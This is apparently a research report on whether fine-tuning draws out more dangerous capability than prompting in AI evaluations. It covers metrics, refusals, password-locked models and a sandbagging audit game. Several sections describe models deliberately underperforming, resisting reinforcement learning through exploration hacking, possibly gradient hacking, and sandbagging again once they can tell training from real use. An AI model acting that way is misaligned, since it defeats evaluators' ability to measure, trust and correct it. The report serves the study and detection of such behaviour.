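# Measured gains from fine-tuning over prompting in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

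## Background: how evaluators draw out a model's abilities, and how a gain is counted

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can cause severe harm or help a person cause it. The usual subjects are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and some outside organizations run them too. Evaluators cannot let a model build a real weapon, so they score it on a safer substitute task and use the score as evidence of the risk.

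Some stand-ins are exam questions, such as WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that *FUSE* (2026) lists in a short survey of the field. Others have the model do tasks on a computer or have experts work with it. For its system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, Anthropic had specialists rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist rated it 0. *FUSE* argues that results in this field come from single vendors or cover one ability at a time, and so do not form a single profile. This also makes it hard to compare gains across studies.

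A model's score on any task depends on how hard the evaluator tries to draw out the model's abilities. Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show the most it can do on a task, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the score the evaluator obtained and the best score the model could have achieved. Researchers can't observe this gap directly, so they can only try a stronger method and see how much the score changes.

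### What rests on a score

Developers tie safeguards to thresholds of ability. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. At the "Critical" level, which covers new kinds of threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising this framework, so its wording may change.

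GPT-6 Astra shows how test results affect such decisions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after its latest evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in hacking. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by September 1 the company had rated the model Critical and delayed parts of its development and release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with stronger protections. At first, only a small group of testers was to have the most advanced hacking functions.

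Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise matches thresholds to protections, such as automated filters on what users ask and receive. A score matters more for some thresholds than for others. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons, and it applies the protections anyway. A few more points on a biology test would hardly change that decision. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of a second threshold, which concerns novel weapons and the replacement of world-leading specialists. This conclusion is much more vulnerable to weak elicitation because it depends on what the model failed to do.

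An evaluator who gets a model to solve 20% of a set of tasks knows that it can solve at least 20%, but a better prompt might have raised the score to 40%. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where "reasonable" excludes a prompt that supplies the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. To prove that a model lacks a capability under this definition, an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those that nobody has thought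 of.

In its 2025 framework, and again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities." The objection is fair, because a developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs grounds to believe that users will not get much more out of it than the testers did, and a lower bound alone doesn't provide them. Much of the interest in fine-tuning comes from the hope that it brings measured capabilities close to the most that users could get out of the model.

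A test score may not be a reliable lower bound on a model's ability if the questions or their solutions were in the training data, because the score may reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about this kind of contamination, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Such tests are also stand-ins for real harm, and better elicitation does not narrow the gap between succeeding on the test and causing that harm.

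### Prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning

A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a hacking exercise in which the organizers hide a string of characters, the "flag", in a practice system, and participants solve the task by finding it. Evaluators use CTFs as a proxy for offensive cyber skill because a computer can check the answer at once and no real system is harmed. Suppose an evaluator has a practice website with a flag hidden behind its login page, and a language model that has so far failed to find it.

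She can begin with prompting, which changes the text she gives the model but not the model itself. She might explain that this is an exercise, ask for a plan before any action, or paste in three solved exercises as examples.

She can also improve the scaffolding, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated steps or several attempts. A bare model can only write out the commands it would run. A scaffold runs them on the practice system, returns the results and lets the model continue for, say, thirty steps. Serious testing of agents involves a fair amount of this work. A template safety policy on the website of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has developers try several scaffolds, train the model to use tools and read the transcripts for simple failures.

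Or she can use fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. She might train the model on five hundred solved exercises and then test it on the website, which was not among them. The three exercises from her prompt could also go into the training set, so it is possible to compare prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples. That measures the effect of fine-tuning better than a comparison in which the trained model also gets better examples.

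Training on solved exercises is called supervised fine-tuning, or imitation. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce the demonstrated solution, word by word. This requires good demonstrations, so somebody must already be able to do the task. Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with a grader. The model attempts an exercise many times, the grader gives 1 for a correct flag and 0 for anything else, and the algorithm makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. If the model never finds a flag, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

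Either kind of training can update all the weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-16 correction, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. This makes fine-tuning practical on modest hardware but limits how far the weights can move.

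These methods require different kinds of access. For prompting, the evaluator only needs to send the model text and read its replies. Scaffolding usually requires no more than that, since she can run the surrounding program on her own machines. For fine-tuning, she needs either the weights or a training interface, which lets her submit examples for the developer to train the model on and then query the result. Reinforcement learning requires an interface that also accepts a grader, so one built for imitation isn't enough. LoRA can be used with either the weights or an interface. An evaluator who has the weights can choose her own training method, while one using an interface is limited to the methods the developer offers.

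OpenAI bases its choice of method on what an attacker could do. Under its 2025 framework, testers should generally use the best available scaffolds, and should add methods such as fine-tuning when the company plans to release the model's weights. Opening a model to fine-tuning by customers can also prompt a new assessment under the framework. If users can only query a model, its score after fine-tuning does not describe an attack they could carry out. The evaluator can still use that score to check whether her prompts missed an ability, provided the model had the ability before fine-tuning.

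Greenblatt and colleagues add that fine-tuning does not show how much tools and scaffolds contribute. A fine-tuned model tested without tools may still perform well below its best. The informative comparison gives the original and fine-tuned models the same good scaffold, so that only the weights differ.

### Refusals

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a refusal scores zero even if the model could have done the task. In one set of OpenAI tests that try to get past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed hacking help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An outsider who ran a hacking test on the public version of such a model could mostly be measuring its willingness to help.

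Developers get around this with a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's results in expert red-teaming, in trials with human participants and in some of its automated biology tests, and it took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. That snapshot still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic does not believe this affected its conclusions much.

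An evaluator without a helpful-only version of a model can try to make one through anti-refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to comply with requests it was trained to decline. Task-specific fine-tuning instead trains the dangerous skill itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of its downloadable model gpt-oss, treats the two as separate interventions. The distinction matters because a drop in refusals can raise a score on its own. If a model refuses half the questions on a test and scores 30%, then refuses none after training and scores 60%, it may have learned nothing about the subject. To measure what task-specific fine-tuning adds, an evaluator has to start from a model that already complies.

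### Counting a gain

A rise from 10% to 15% is a gain of 5 percentage points, or a relative gain of 50%. Relative gains look large when the starting score is low. For example, a move from 1% to 2% doubles the score, but the model may have solved only one more task.

Hacking and programming tests often allow several attempts, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The obvious estimate takes the observed success rate p̂ of single attempts and computes 1 − (1 − p̂)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this comes out consistently too low, and gave an unbiased alternative, which *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes as standard in its field. The evaluator makes n attempts, with n at least k, counts the c successes, and computes

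$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. With 20 attempts and 2 successes, the formula gives a pass@5 of 45%, while the obvious estimate gives 41%. The evaluator averages the results over the exercises to get a figure for the whole test.

The third measure sets a gain against a reference. Performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between a weak and a strong model's scores that an intervention closes:

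$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{fine-tuned} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong} - \text{weak}}$$

"Weak" is the model before fine-tuning and "strong" is usually a more capable model. A PGR of 0 means no gain and 1 means the fine-tuned model matches the strong model's score, though values outside that range can occur. When the weak and strong scores are close together, the denominator is small, so chance differences can change the result greatly. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) uses PGR and includes a noise filter in its calculation. PGR is also a poor measure of the elicitation gap, because the stronger model's score doesn't indicate the best score the weaker model could reach.

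These units can give very different figures for the same gain. In a hypothetical test of 100 CTF exercises, a model with good prompts and a good scaffold has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 exercises and no chance of solving the other 80, so it solves 10 on average. Fine-tuning raises its chance on each of those 20 to 75%, so it then solves 15 on average.

| Measure | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
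| pass@1, in percentage points | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| pass@1, relative | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| PGR, if the strong model scores 20% | 0 | 0.5 | half the gap |
| PGR, if the strong model scores 60% | 0 | 0.1 | a tenth of the gap |
| pass@10, in percentage points | 20% | 20% | about 0 |

One could accurately report that fine-tuning raised performance by half, that it closed a tenth of the gap to a better model, or that it made no difference to an attacker with ten attempts. The third description depends on which exercises improved. If the training had left performance on the first 20 exercises unchanged and given the model an even chance on each of 10 new ones, pass@1 would still be 15%, but pass@10 would have risen from 20% to 30%. Ten attempts are also more useful in some fields than in others. An attacker who finds a flag knows which attempt worked, whereas a faulty laboratory procedure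 may look fine until somebody has tried it.

If the evaluator runs each exercise once before training and once after, chance alone gives the measured gain a standard error of about 3 points, so a true gain of 5 points could easily be measured as 2 or 8.

How large are the gains from fine-tuning over good prompting and scaffolding in the published studies, and how consistent are they across models and tasks? Are they large and consistent enough to justify giving outside evaluators a standard right to fine-tune?

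## Why fine-tuning might raise a score, and when it teaches instead of reveals

A model can fail a hacking exercise because it refuses to try, performs below its ability, writes commands in a form the scaffold can't run, or doesn't know how to break in. Fine-tuning can fix any of these problems and raise the score. The first score understated how dangerous the original model was if the model only needed help with the format, but not if it learned the skill during training.

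METR's (2024) guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities sort failures by how hard they are to fix. A little training data, a change to the scaffold or a bug fix removes a "spurious" failure, and the same fix works on nearly every other task. "Real" failures, such as missing expertise or faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. METR tells evaluators to fix spurious failures even during the final test, but to count real ones against the model if the evaluators could not fix them on practice tasks beforehand. METR based this scheme on experience with testing models, calls it "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and had not checked by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

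### Four routes to a higher score

The simplest way fine-tuning can raise a score is by removing refusals. METR expects a small amount of fine-tuning to do this. It groups refusals with related habits, such as wrongly claiming to have no internet access, or doing half the task and suggesting that somebody else finish it. An evaluator with a good helpful-only model already has most of this gain. Prompting is a less reliable way to remove refusals, particularly for a model that refuses as often as Astra does.

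Fine-tuning can also undo underperformance that does not look like refusal. A model is sandbagging if it scores below its real ability on a test. It might do this strategically, to appear safer than it is, but developers can also cause it by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a botched attempt to delete dangerous knowledge could leave it hidden in the model. Anti-refusal training might likewise remove open refusals but leave less obvious underperformance. So neither a prompt nor a helpful-only model is sure to bring out the full ability. In their experiment with models trained to hide an ability, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored it where anti-refusal training did not, but this fine-tuning sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing.

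Third, the model may be able and willing to do the task but handle the test badly, for example by putting its answer in the wrong place or misusing a tool. A helpful-only model has no particular advantage here, but good prompts and scaffolds can fix much of the problem. METR notes that some failures disappear if every prompt includes the same few facts, such as the date and how the tools work. Other habits are harder to correct with a general instruction. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of its budget, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.

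Unfamiliarity with a test can greatly lower a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored about 27 percentage points higher than the original on average. This gap almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel briefly trained every model in the same way, using reinforcement learning first on one solved problem and then on the test questions, where they treated the model's own most common answer as correct.

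This preparation supplied only one correct answer from outside, so it can hardly have taught the original model much mathematics. The models also did nearly as well on held-out questions as on those used in the preparation, which counts against simple overfitting. Most of the published gain therefore seems to have come from familiarity with the task. The exception was a model that had been trained on the output of a much stronger one and kept its advantage. On a test of clinical diagnosis, the same preparation raised accuracy from a low level to one comparable to that of human doctors. Wang and Heckel worked with small models and harmless subjects, but a test of laboratory planning or hacking could easily be just as unfamiliar to a model.

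They also found that the gain from supervised fine-tuning can depend on the training data. When they trained a smaller model on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on one mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset the examples came from. An evaluator who finds no gain from fine-tuning may therefore have picked the wrong data.

Finally, fine-tuning can add knowledge or skill. A helpful-only model won't refuse a question, but it will still answer wrongly if it lacks the knowledge or skill. Prompting can also supply knowledge, through documents or worked examples. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) offers a proof that a model not fine-tuned for a task can approximate one that was if its prompt includes examples, assuming unlimited computation and access to the whole fine-tuning dataset. Real prompts have limited room,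 so the proof doesn't settle which method works better in practice. It also doesn't show that the model already had the ability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, since the prompt could supply the skill itself, as one containing an entire virology course would.

### Measuring whether training revealed or taught

Fine-tuning reveals an ability when it removes refusals, undoes underperformance or fixes the format, and teaches one when it adds knowledge or skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why this difference matters for safety. An attacker with few resources may need only a little data and computing power to bring out an ability the model already has, but must find the relevant information before teaching it a new one. Scores before and after training don't distinguish the two cases, because they can rise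 from zero to the same level whether the ability was hidden or missing.

Donoway and colleagues propose to count how much information the model absorbs from the training data. Before the model trains on each example, they measure how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's current predictions. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a surprise costs a lot. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new answers would cost after training:

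$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

EDL stands for excess description length, ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the *i*-th answer just before it trains on that answer, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the trained model's average loss on new questions.

Suppose two models start out guessing at random on a four-option exam, so each answer takes 2 bits to encode. Both train on 1,000 questions and finish at 0.5 bits per answer. The first drops to 0.5 after ten questions, so its total is 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.5 = 515 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.5 leaves an EDL of 15 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole run and averages 1.25 bits per answer, so its EDL is 1,250 − 500 = 750 bits. Their exam scores could be identical before and after training, but the first model apparently needed only a hint about what to do, while the second had to learn the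 subject.

The measure can mislead because a model often picks up the answer format in the first few examples, which can look like a burst of revealed ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training algorithm. Their paper supports the idea with theorems and simplified examples, and experiments elsewhere are consistent with it. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many of its cases, a single example was enough for the model to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

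Researchers can also limit how many weights training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even LoRA can train more than 100,000 numbers for a single large matrix, far more than revealing an ability seems to require. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adds a comparison with control models. Researchers train a random fraction of the weights, usually for 100 steps, and divide the resulting score by the score from training all of them. If the suspect model does much better under this restriction than similar-sized models believed to lack the behavior, it probably had the behavior already.

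An evaluator could apply this by reporting the score after fine-tuning on one example, ten, a hundred and so on. An early jump would suggest that fine-tuning revealed an ability the model already had, while a slow climb would suggest that it taught a new one. *Bits That Count* tested this distinction on subjects such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. The distinction may be less clear for dangerous tasks, since a model could know every step of a procedure and still need to learn how to combine them.

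### When a test result puts a limit on the risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an early 2025 blog post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI, sets out what an evaluator must believe before treating a test result as an upper limit. It separates two things that a developer might want to bound. The first is what people could do with the model. To bound this, the developer compares the testers with the likely attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than the lone terrorists it stands in for. The second is what the model itself might do in real use if it performs better there than in the test. The post's numbered premises concern this second problem.

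If the developer prompts a helpful-only model, the argument needs three premises:

1. The developer has listed the plausible ways in which the model might underperform.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them.
3. Any that remain are unlikely.

The second premise is plausible for tendencies that show up on many tasks. If helpful-only training includes some dangerous requests, an aversion to causing harm should appear during the training, which can then remove it. But a model might sandbag only on the few tests that matter most, and this behavior might never appear during general training. The developer then has to rely on the third premise and argue that such selective sandbagging is unlikely.

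Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it is unable to work out how to, its scores follow the trend from earlier models, or its performance drops in the usual way as problems get harder. Underperformance on only a few tasks would tend to stand out against these patterns, while underperformance on many would have to persist despite engineers' efforts to improve the model. Redwood judged that models at the time of its post were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough.

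Capability-specific fine-tuning, which this report calls task-specific, needs different premises:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalizes underperformance.
3. Where the signal penalizes it, training removes it.

The argument for prompting depends on what the model is inclined to do, which is hard to observe, while the argument for fine-tuning depends more on the training data, the grader and the learning process, which the evaluator can at least partly control. Fine-tuning takes more labor, though, because each dangerous skill needs its own training set, whereas one helpful-only model can be used for many tests.

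The training data must cover whatever the model might hold back on. Drawing the training and test tasks at random from the same pool helps, but the pool may be small. A Redwood Research post imagines ten dangerous tasks split into two groups of five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task lands in the test group, the training set won't cover it. Making the two sets more alike reduces this risk, but the model may then learn the skill from the training set. The post gives the example of a model that must misbehave only when it sees the date "2024". Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this with training.

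The grader must distinguish good attempts from mediocre ones, which is easy in a CTF but much harder for a plan that nobody will carry out. Supervised fine-tuning has no grader, but its demonstrations must be as good as the model's own best work. Human demonstrations may fall short because models often succeed using different methods. In one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, and a model trained to copy the humans might do worse than one using its own methods.

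*The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, a 2023 forum post, makes a related distinction between tasks that people can only check and tasks that they can also perform. For example, a computer might show a blue banana on its screen only if somebody hacks it. Anyone can check for the banana, but an evaluator who can't hack the machine can't demonstrate the task. If the model never produces a successful attempt, she has nothing to reward either. The post expresses uncertainty about whether existing training methods can reliably draw out such abilities, and more optimism about tasks that people can perform themselves.

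Even with good data and a good signal, training may not work. Redwood Research expects supervised fine-tuning to remove sandbagging quickly in many cases, because "do not sandbag" is a simple change, much like "do not refuse". But it also gives reasons why fine-tuning might fail. Demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few. Rare sandbagging has little effect on the average training loss, so it could persist. And some abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, might not have come from direct training, so fine-tuning might not bring them out.

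A more speculative worry is that a model could interfere with its own supervised training. The forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that current models would find this hard. Researchers with full control over the weights have tried to build models that resist further training, and several hundred steps of fine-tuning still undid one leading method. A model that controls only its own outputs and internal activity should do no better, though someone may yet invent a better method.

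A model might also resist reinforcement learning by never trying the actions that the grader would reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist in this way, then restored the hidden ability with supervised fine-tuning. They also found that current frontier models can reason about the strategy when given enough information about their training, though that is far from carrying it out. Still, Redwood Research's judgment that models can't sandbag selectively is almost two years old, and a developer who wants to rely on prompting alone now needs new evidence for that judgment.

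### Whether a fine-tuned score can be too high

These premises protect against a score that is too low, but fine-tuning can also make a score too high. If an evaluator trains a model on a billion tokens of virology papers and then gives it a virology exam, the score will probably rise a lot, even if the same papers were in the original training data. With enough material, almost any capable model might pass almost any test of knowledge. A high score would then show that the model can learn virology. If every model passes the threshold after training, evaluators can't use it to tell which models are dangerous.

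This is a serious objection to treating the fine-tuned score as a fact about the original model, but whether it is also an objection to the test depends on who the attacker is. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, the attacker can train the model on virology papers too, so the taught gain is part of the risk. METR gives this as one of its main reasons for improving a model before testing it, and counts employees who can modify the model as possible attackers.

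Even then, the evaluator shouldn't use more training than the attacker could manage. A laboratory with specialist staff and private data might teach a model things that a small group could not, so Redwood Research's comparison of labor and skill applies here too. The attacker could also read the papers he would train on, or search them with an ordinary model, so the added danger is what the trained model lets him do beyond that.

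An attacker who can use a model only through a guarded interface can't train it on virology papers. Gains from teaching are therefore irrelevant to him, and gains from removing refusals matter only if he can get past the safeguards. But he might achieve gains from better formatting or tool use with a clever prompt. METR notes that it is hard to put an upper limit on what prompting and tools can do, particularly when a model has many users trying different approaches. To check a closed model for gains that prompting might achieve, the evaluator should use so little fine-tuning that it is unlikely to have taught the skill. Some developers also let customers fine-tune through an interface that screens the data. In that case, a taught gain matters to the extent that the necessary data would pass the screen.

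Sandbagging also matters less if the only concern is human misuse. *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* observes that a model that holds back from evaluators may hold back from attackers too. Evaluators who are as good as attackers at drawing out abilities should therefore get roughly accurate results. This reasoning fails if the model behaves differently in tests and in real use, or if the developer is worried about what the model will do on its own.

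Someone who steals a closed model's weights can fine-tune it as freely as an open model. An evaluator who can't rule out theft has reason to report two fine-tuned scores, one after training on a handful of examples and one after as much training as a realistic thief could afford.

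## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities

If an evaluator fine-tunes an ordinary model and its score on a hacking test rises from 30% to 50%, she still doesn't know whether 50% is the highest it can score. Since 2024, researchers have addressed this by building models whose hidden ability they know in advance. They train a model that is good at a task to do it badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to restore the ability without the password, and compare the model's score with its score when the password is given.

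### How a password lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced these password-locked models in 2024. They started with models of about 7 billion parameters and trained them on a set of problems, half of which included the password and were paired with strong answers. The other half had no password and were paired with answers from a much weaker model, usually the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B. The trained models do well when the prompt includes the password and otherwise imitate the weak model, including its mistakes.

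The main experiments covered programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. None of these tasks involves a dangerous ability, so the results concern how hidden abilities come back in general.

Performance gap recovered is easier to interpret here than in most studies because both reference scores come from the same model. Its score when locked replaces the weak model's score, and its score with the password replaces the strong model's. A model that scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after fine-tuning has recovered 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75% of the gap.

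### Good and bad demonstrations

When the answer was a long text, such as a program or a worked solution, fine-tuning repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example is too little to teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that the training revealed an existing ability. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize.

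Code critiques were an exception. The model stayed well below its score with the password, no matter how many reference critiques it trained on. The strong behavior unlocked by the password had come partly from reinforcement learning and was better than the reference critiques. Training on demonstrations from the strong model itself brought the score very close to the ceiling.

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often gets these problems wrong, the models scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below their own scores with the password. Adding more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model for weapons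 and hacking tasks on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the earlier model was much worse at these tasks, Claude 3 may have learned to answer closer to that model's level.

In the forum post *Hypotheses for what is going on*, Roger, one of the paper's authors, describes training a locked mathematics model for 200 steps on just two answers from a weak model. The locked model's score on other problems rose, even though the training rewarded it only for reproducing poor work. This seems to be partly because poor answers share some words with good ones. When the researchers trained only on words that were more likely under the weak behavior, the effect shrank by about half. It was also much smaller in a model that started out specialized in code. Roger calls many of the results preliminary, but they suggest that almost any concentrated training can damage some locks.

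Greenblatt and colleagues found that training locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area could restore performance in others. In mathematics, examples from a single topic or difficulty level restored performance on the rest, and a model locked on both mathematics and programming recovered in both after training on one. This mostly held even when each area had its own password, though transfer on MMLU varied by subject. Training on a subject that had not been part of the lock restored much less performance.

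### When the evaluator has only a grader

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for tasks where nobody can write a good demonstration but a computer can check an answer. In the simplest, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code critiques. It did much worse in mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at competition problems that there were hardly any correct solutions to reinforce.

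The design of the locks probably made reinforcement learning work better than it would on a real model. The researchers had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one so that it would at least attempt the task, which gave the algorithm some good behavior to reinforce. They warn that a real model might never try its hidden ability. The models that Jang and colleagues trained to resist reinforcement learning resisted it in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks.

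*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, examines cases where evaluators can't fully verify a model's answers and must rely on weaker models to write demonstrations and grade the results. The model tested was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that gave plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time when instructed to. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini recovered 85 to 94% of the model's performance, but recovery in mathematics fell to 40% when the answers came from the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak grader. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99%, even with the weakest supervisor. These figures come from The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models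 from intentionally playing dumb*.

Fine-tuning on ten verified answers recovered 83 to 99%, nearly as much as the two-stage method. An evaluator who can get an expert to write ten good answers may therefore not need the full two-stage method. It's unclear how well this result applies to dangerous tasks, since the test problems were short and had definite answers, while a plan for a laboratory procedure is long and hard to verify.

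Recovery also depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the researchers built a version that could tell them apart, recovery with the weakest supervisor dropped from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Such a model can answer properly during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

### An audit in which the testers did not know the answer

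In those experiments the researchers, unlike an outside evaluator, knew that their model was hiding something. In 2025 Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, staged a contest to see how well testers do without that knowledge. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, hid abilities. Both were based on Llama 3.3 70B and imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B when locked. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, while Oak underperformed only on a set of 78 capture-the-flag exercises. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, hid nothing, although the red team gave two of them distracting habits.

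In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and on prompting, with worked examples and sixteen other system prompts. Prompting was a very poor way to identify sandbaggers. Honest models often improved as much or more, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar, a sandbagger, gained less from prompting than Yew, an honest model. The blue team judged only one of the five models correctly, flagging Oak after a prompt raised its hacking score by 8 points. It also suspected all three honest models and named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy.

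The second phase allowed fine-tuning and gave the team another 80 person-hours. For each test, the team trained the model repeatedly on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a problem, then kept the version that scored highest. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team correctly changed its verdict on that model. It also stopped suspecting Maple but withdrew its correct verdict on Oak. Its number of correct verdicts rose only from one to two, below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

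The mistake about Oak came from training on the wrong tasks. The team ran out of time to set up training on exercises that use tools, so it fine-tuned Oak on reasoning and programming questions instead and found no improvement in hacking. The same approach had worked on Cedar, which gained 17 points on the hacking exercises after training on one science question. The difference fits what Greenblatt and colleagues saw with subjects outside the lock. Training on other tasks can undo a general tendency to underperform, but Oak did not underperform on reasoning questions, so the training had nothing to correct.

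Anti-refusal training failed on both sandbaggers. It quickly brought refusals close to zero, but no model's scores improved and most got worse. This kind of training has worked on locked models in other studies, though Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test. Their result suggests that a helpful-only version of Oak would have looked just as weak at hacking as the original.

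### What Oak's numbers show about false positives

After the contest, the researchers ran an experiment that the blue team had not had time for. They fine-tuned each model on one demonstration of the relevant test, which fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers.

On the hacking exercises, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by 13. The lock was therefore hiding 13 points, and the other 22 or so cannot have come from undoing it. The performance gap recovered was 35 ÷ 13, or roughly 270%.

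Those 22 points have several plausible sources. A transcript from a much stronger model shows how to use the tools and when to try something else, and Llama 3.3 70B may have been bad at both before anyone locked it. The red team's training may also have damaged the model in ways the password did not repair. Luck probably added something too, because the method kept the version that scored highest on the test itself. Cedar also always ended up above its score with the password. The password score therefore reliably measures what the builder hid, but it isn't a true upper limit on what the model can do.

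Models without hidden abilities also improved after training. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B used as a trusted reference gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. The contest rules defined a sandbagger as a model whose score rose by at least 10 points on some test when it was given the password. A 10-point rise after training could therefore come from a sandbagger that barely met this definition or from an honest model that had needed an example. Because of Baobab's gain, the blue team remained convinced that it was sandbagging.

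Gains on tic-tac-toe were even larger, and most models reached nearly 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

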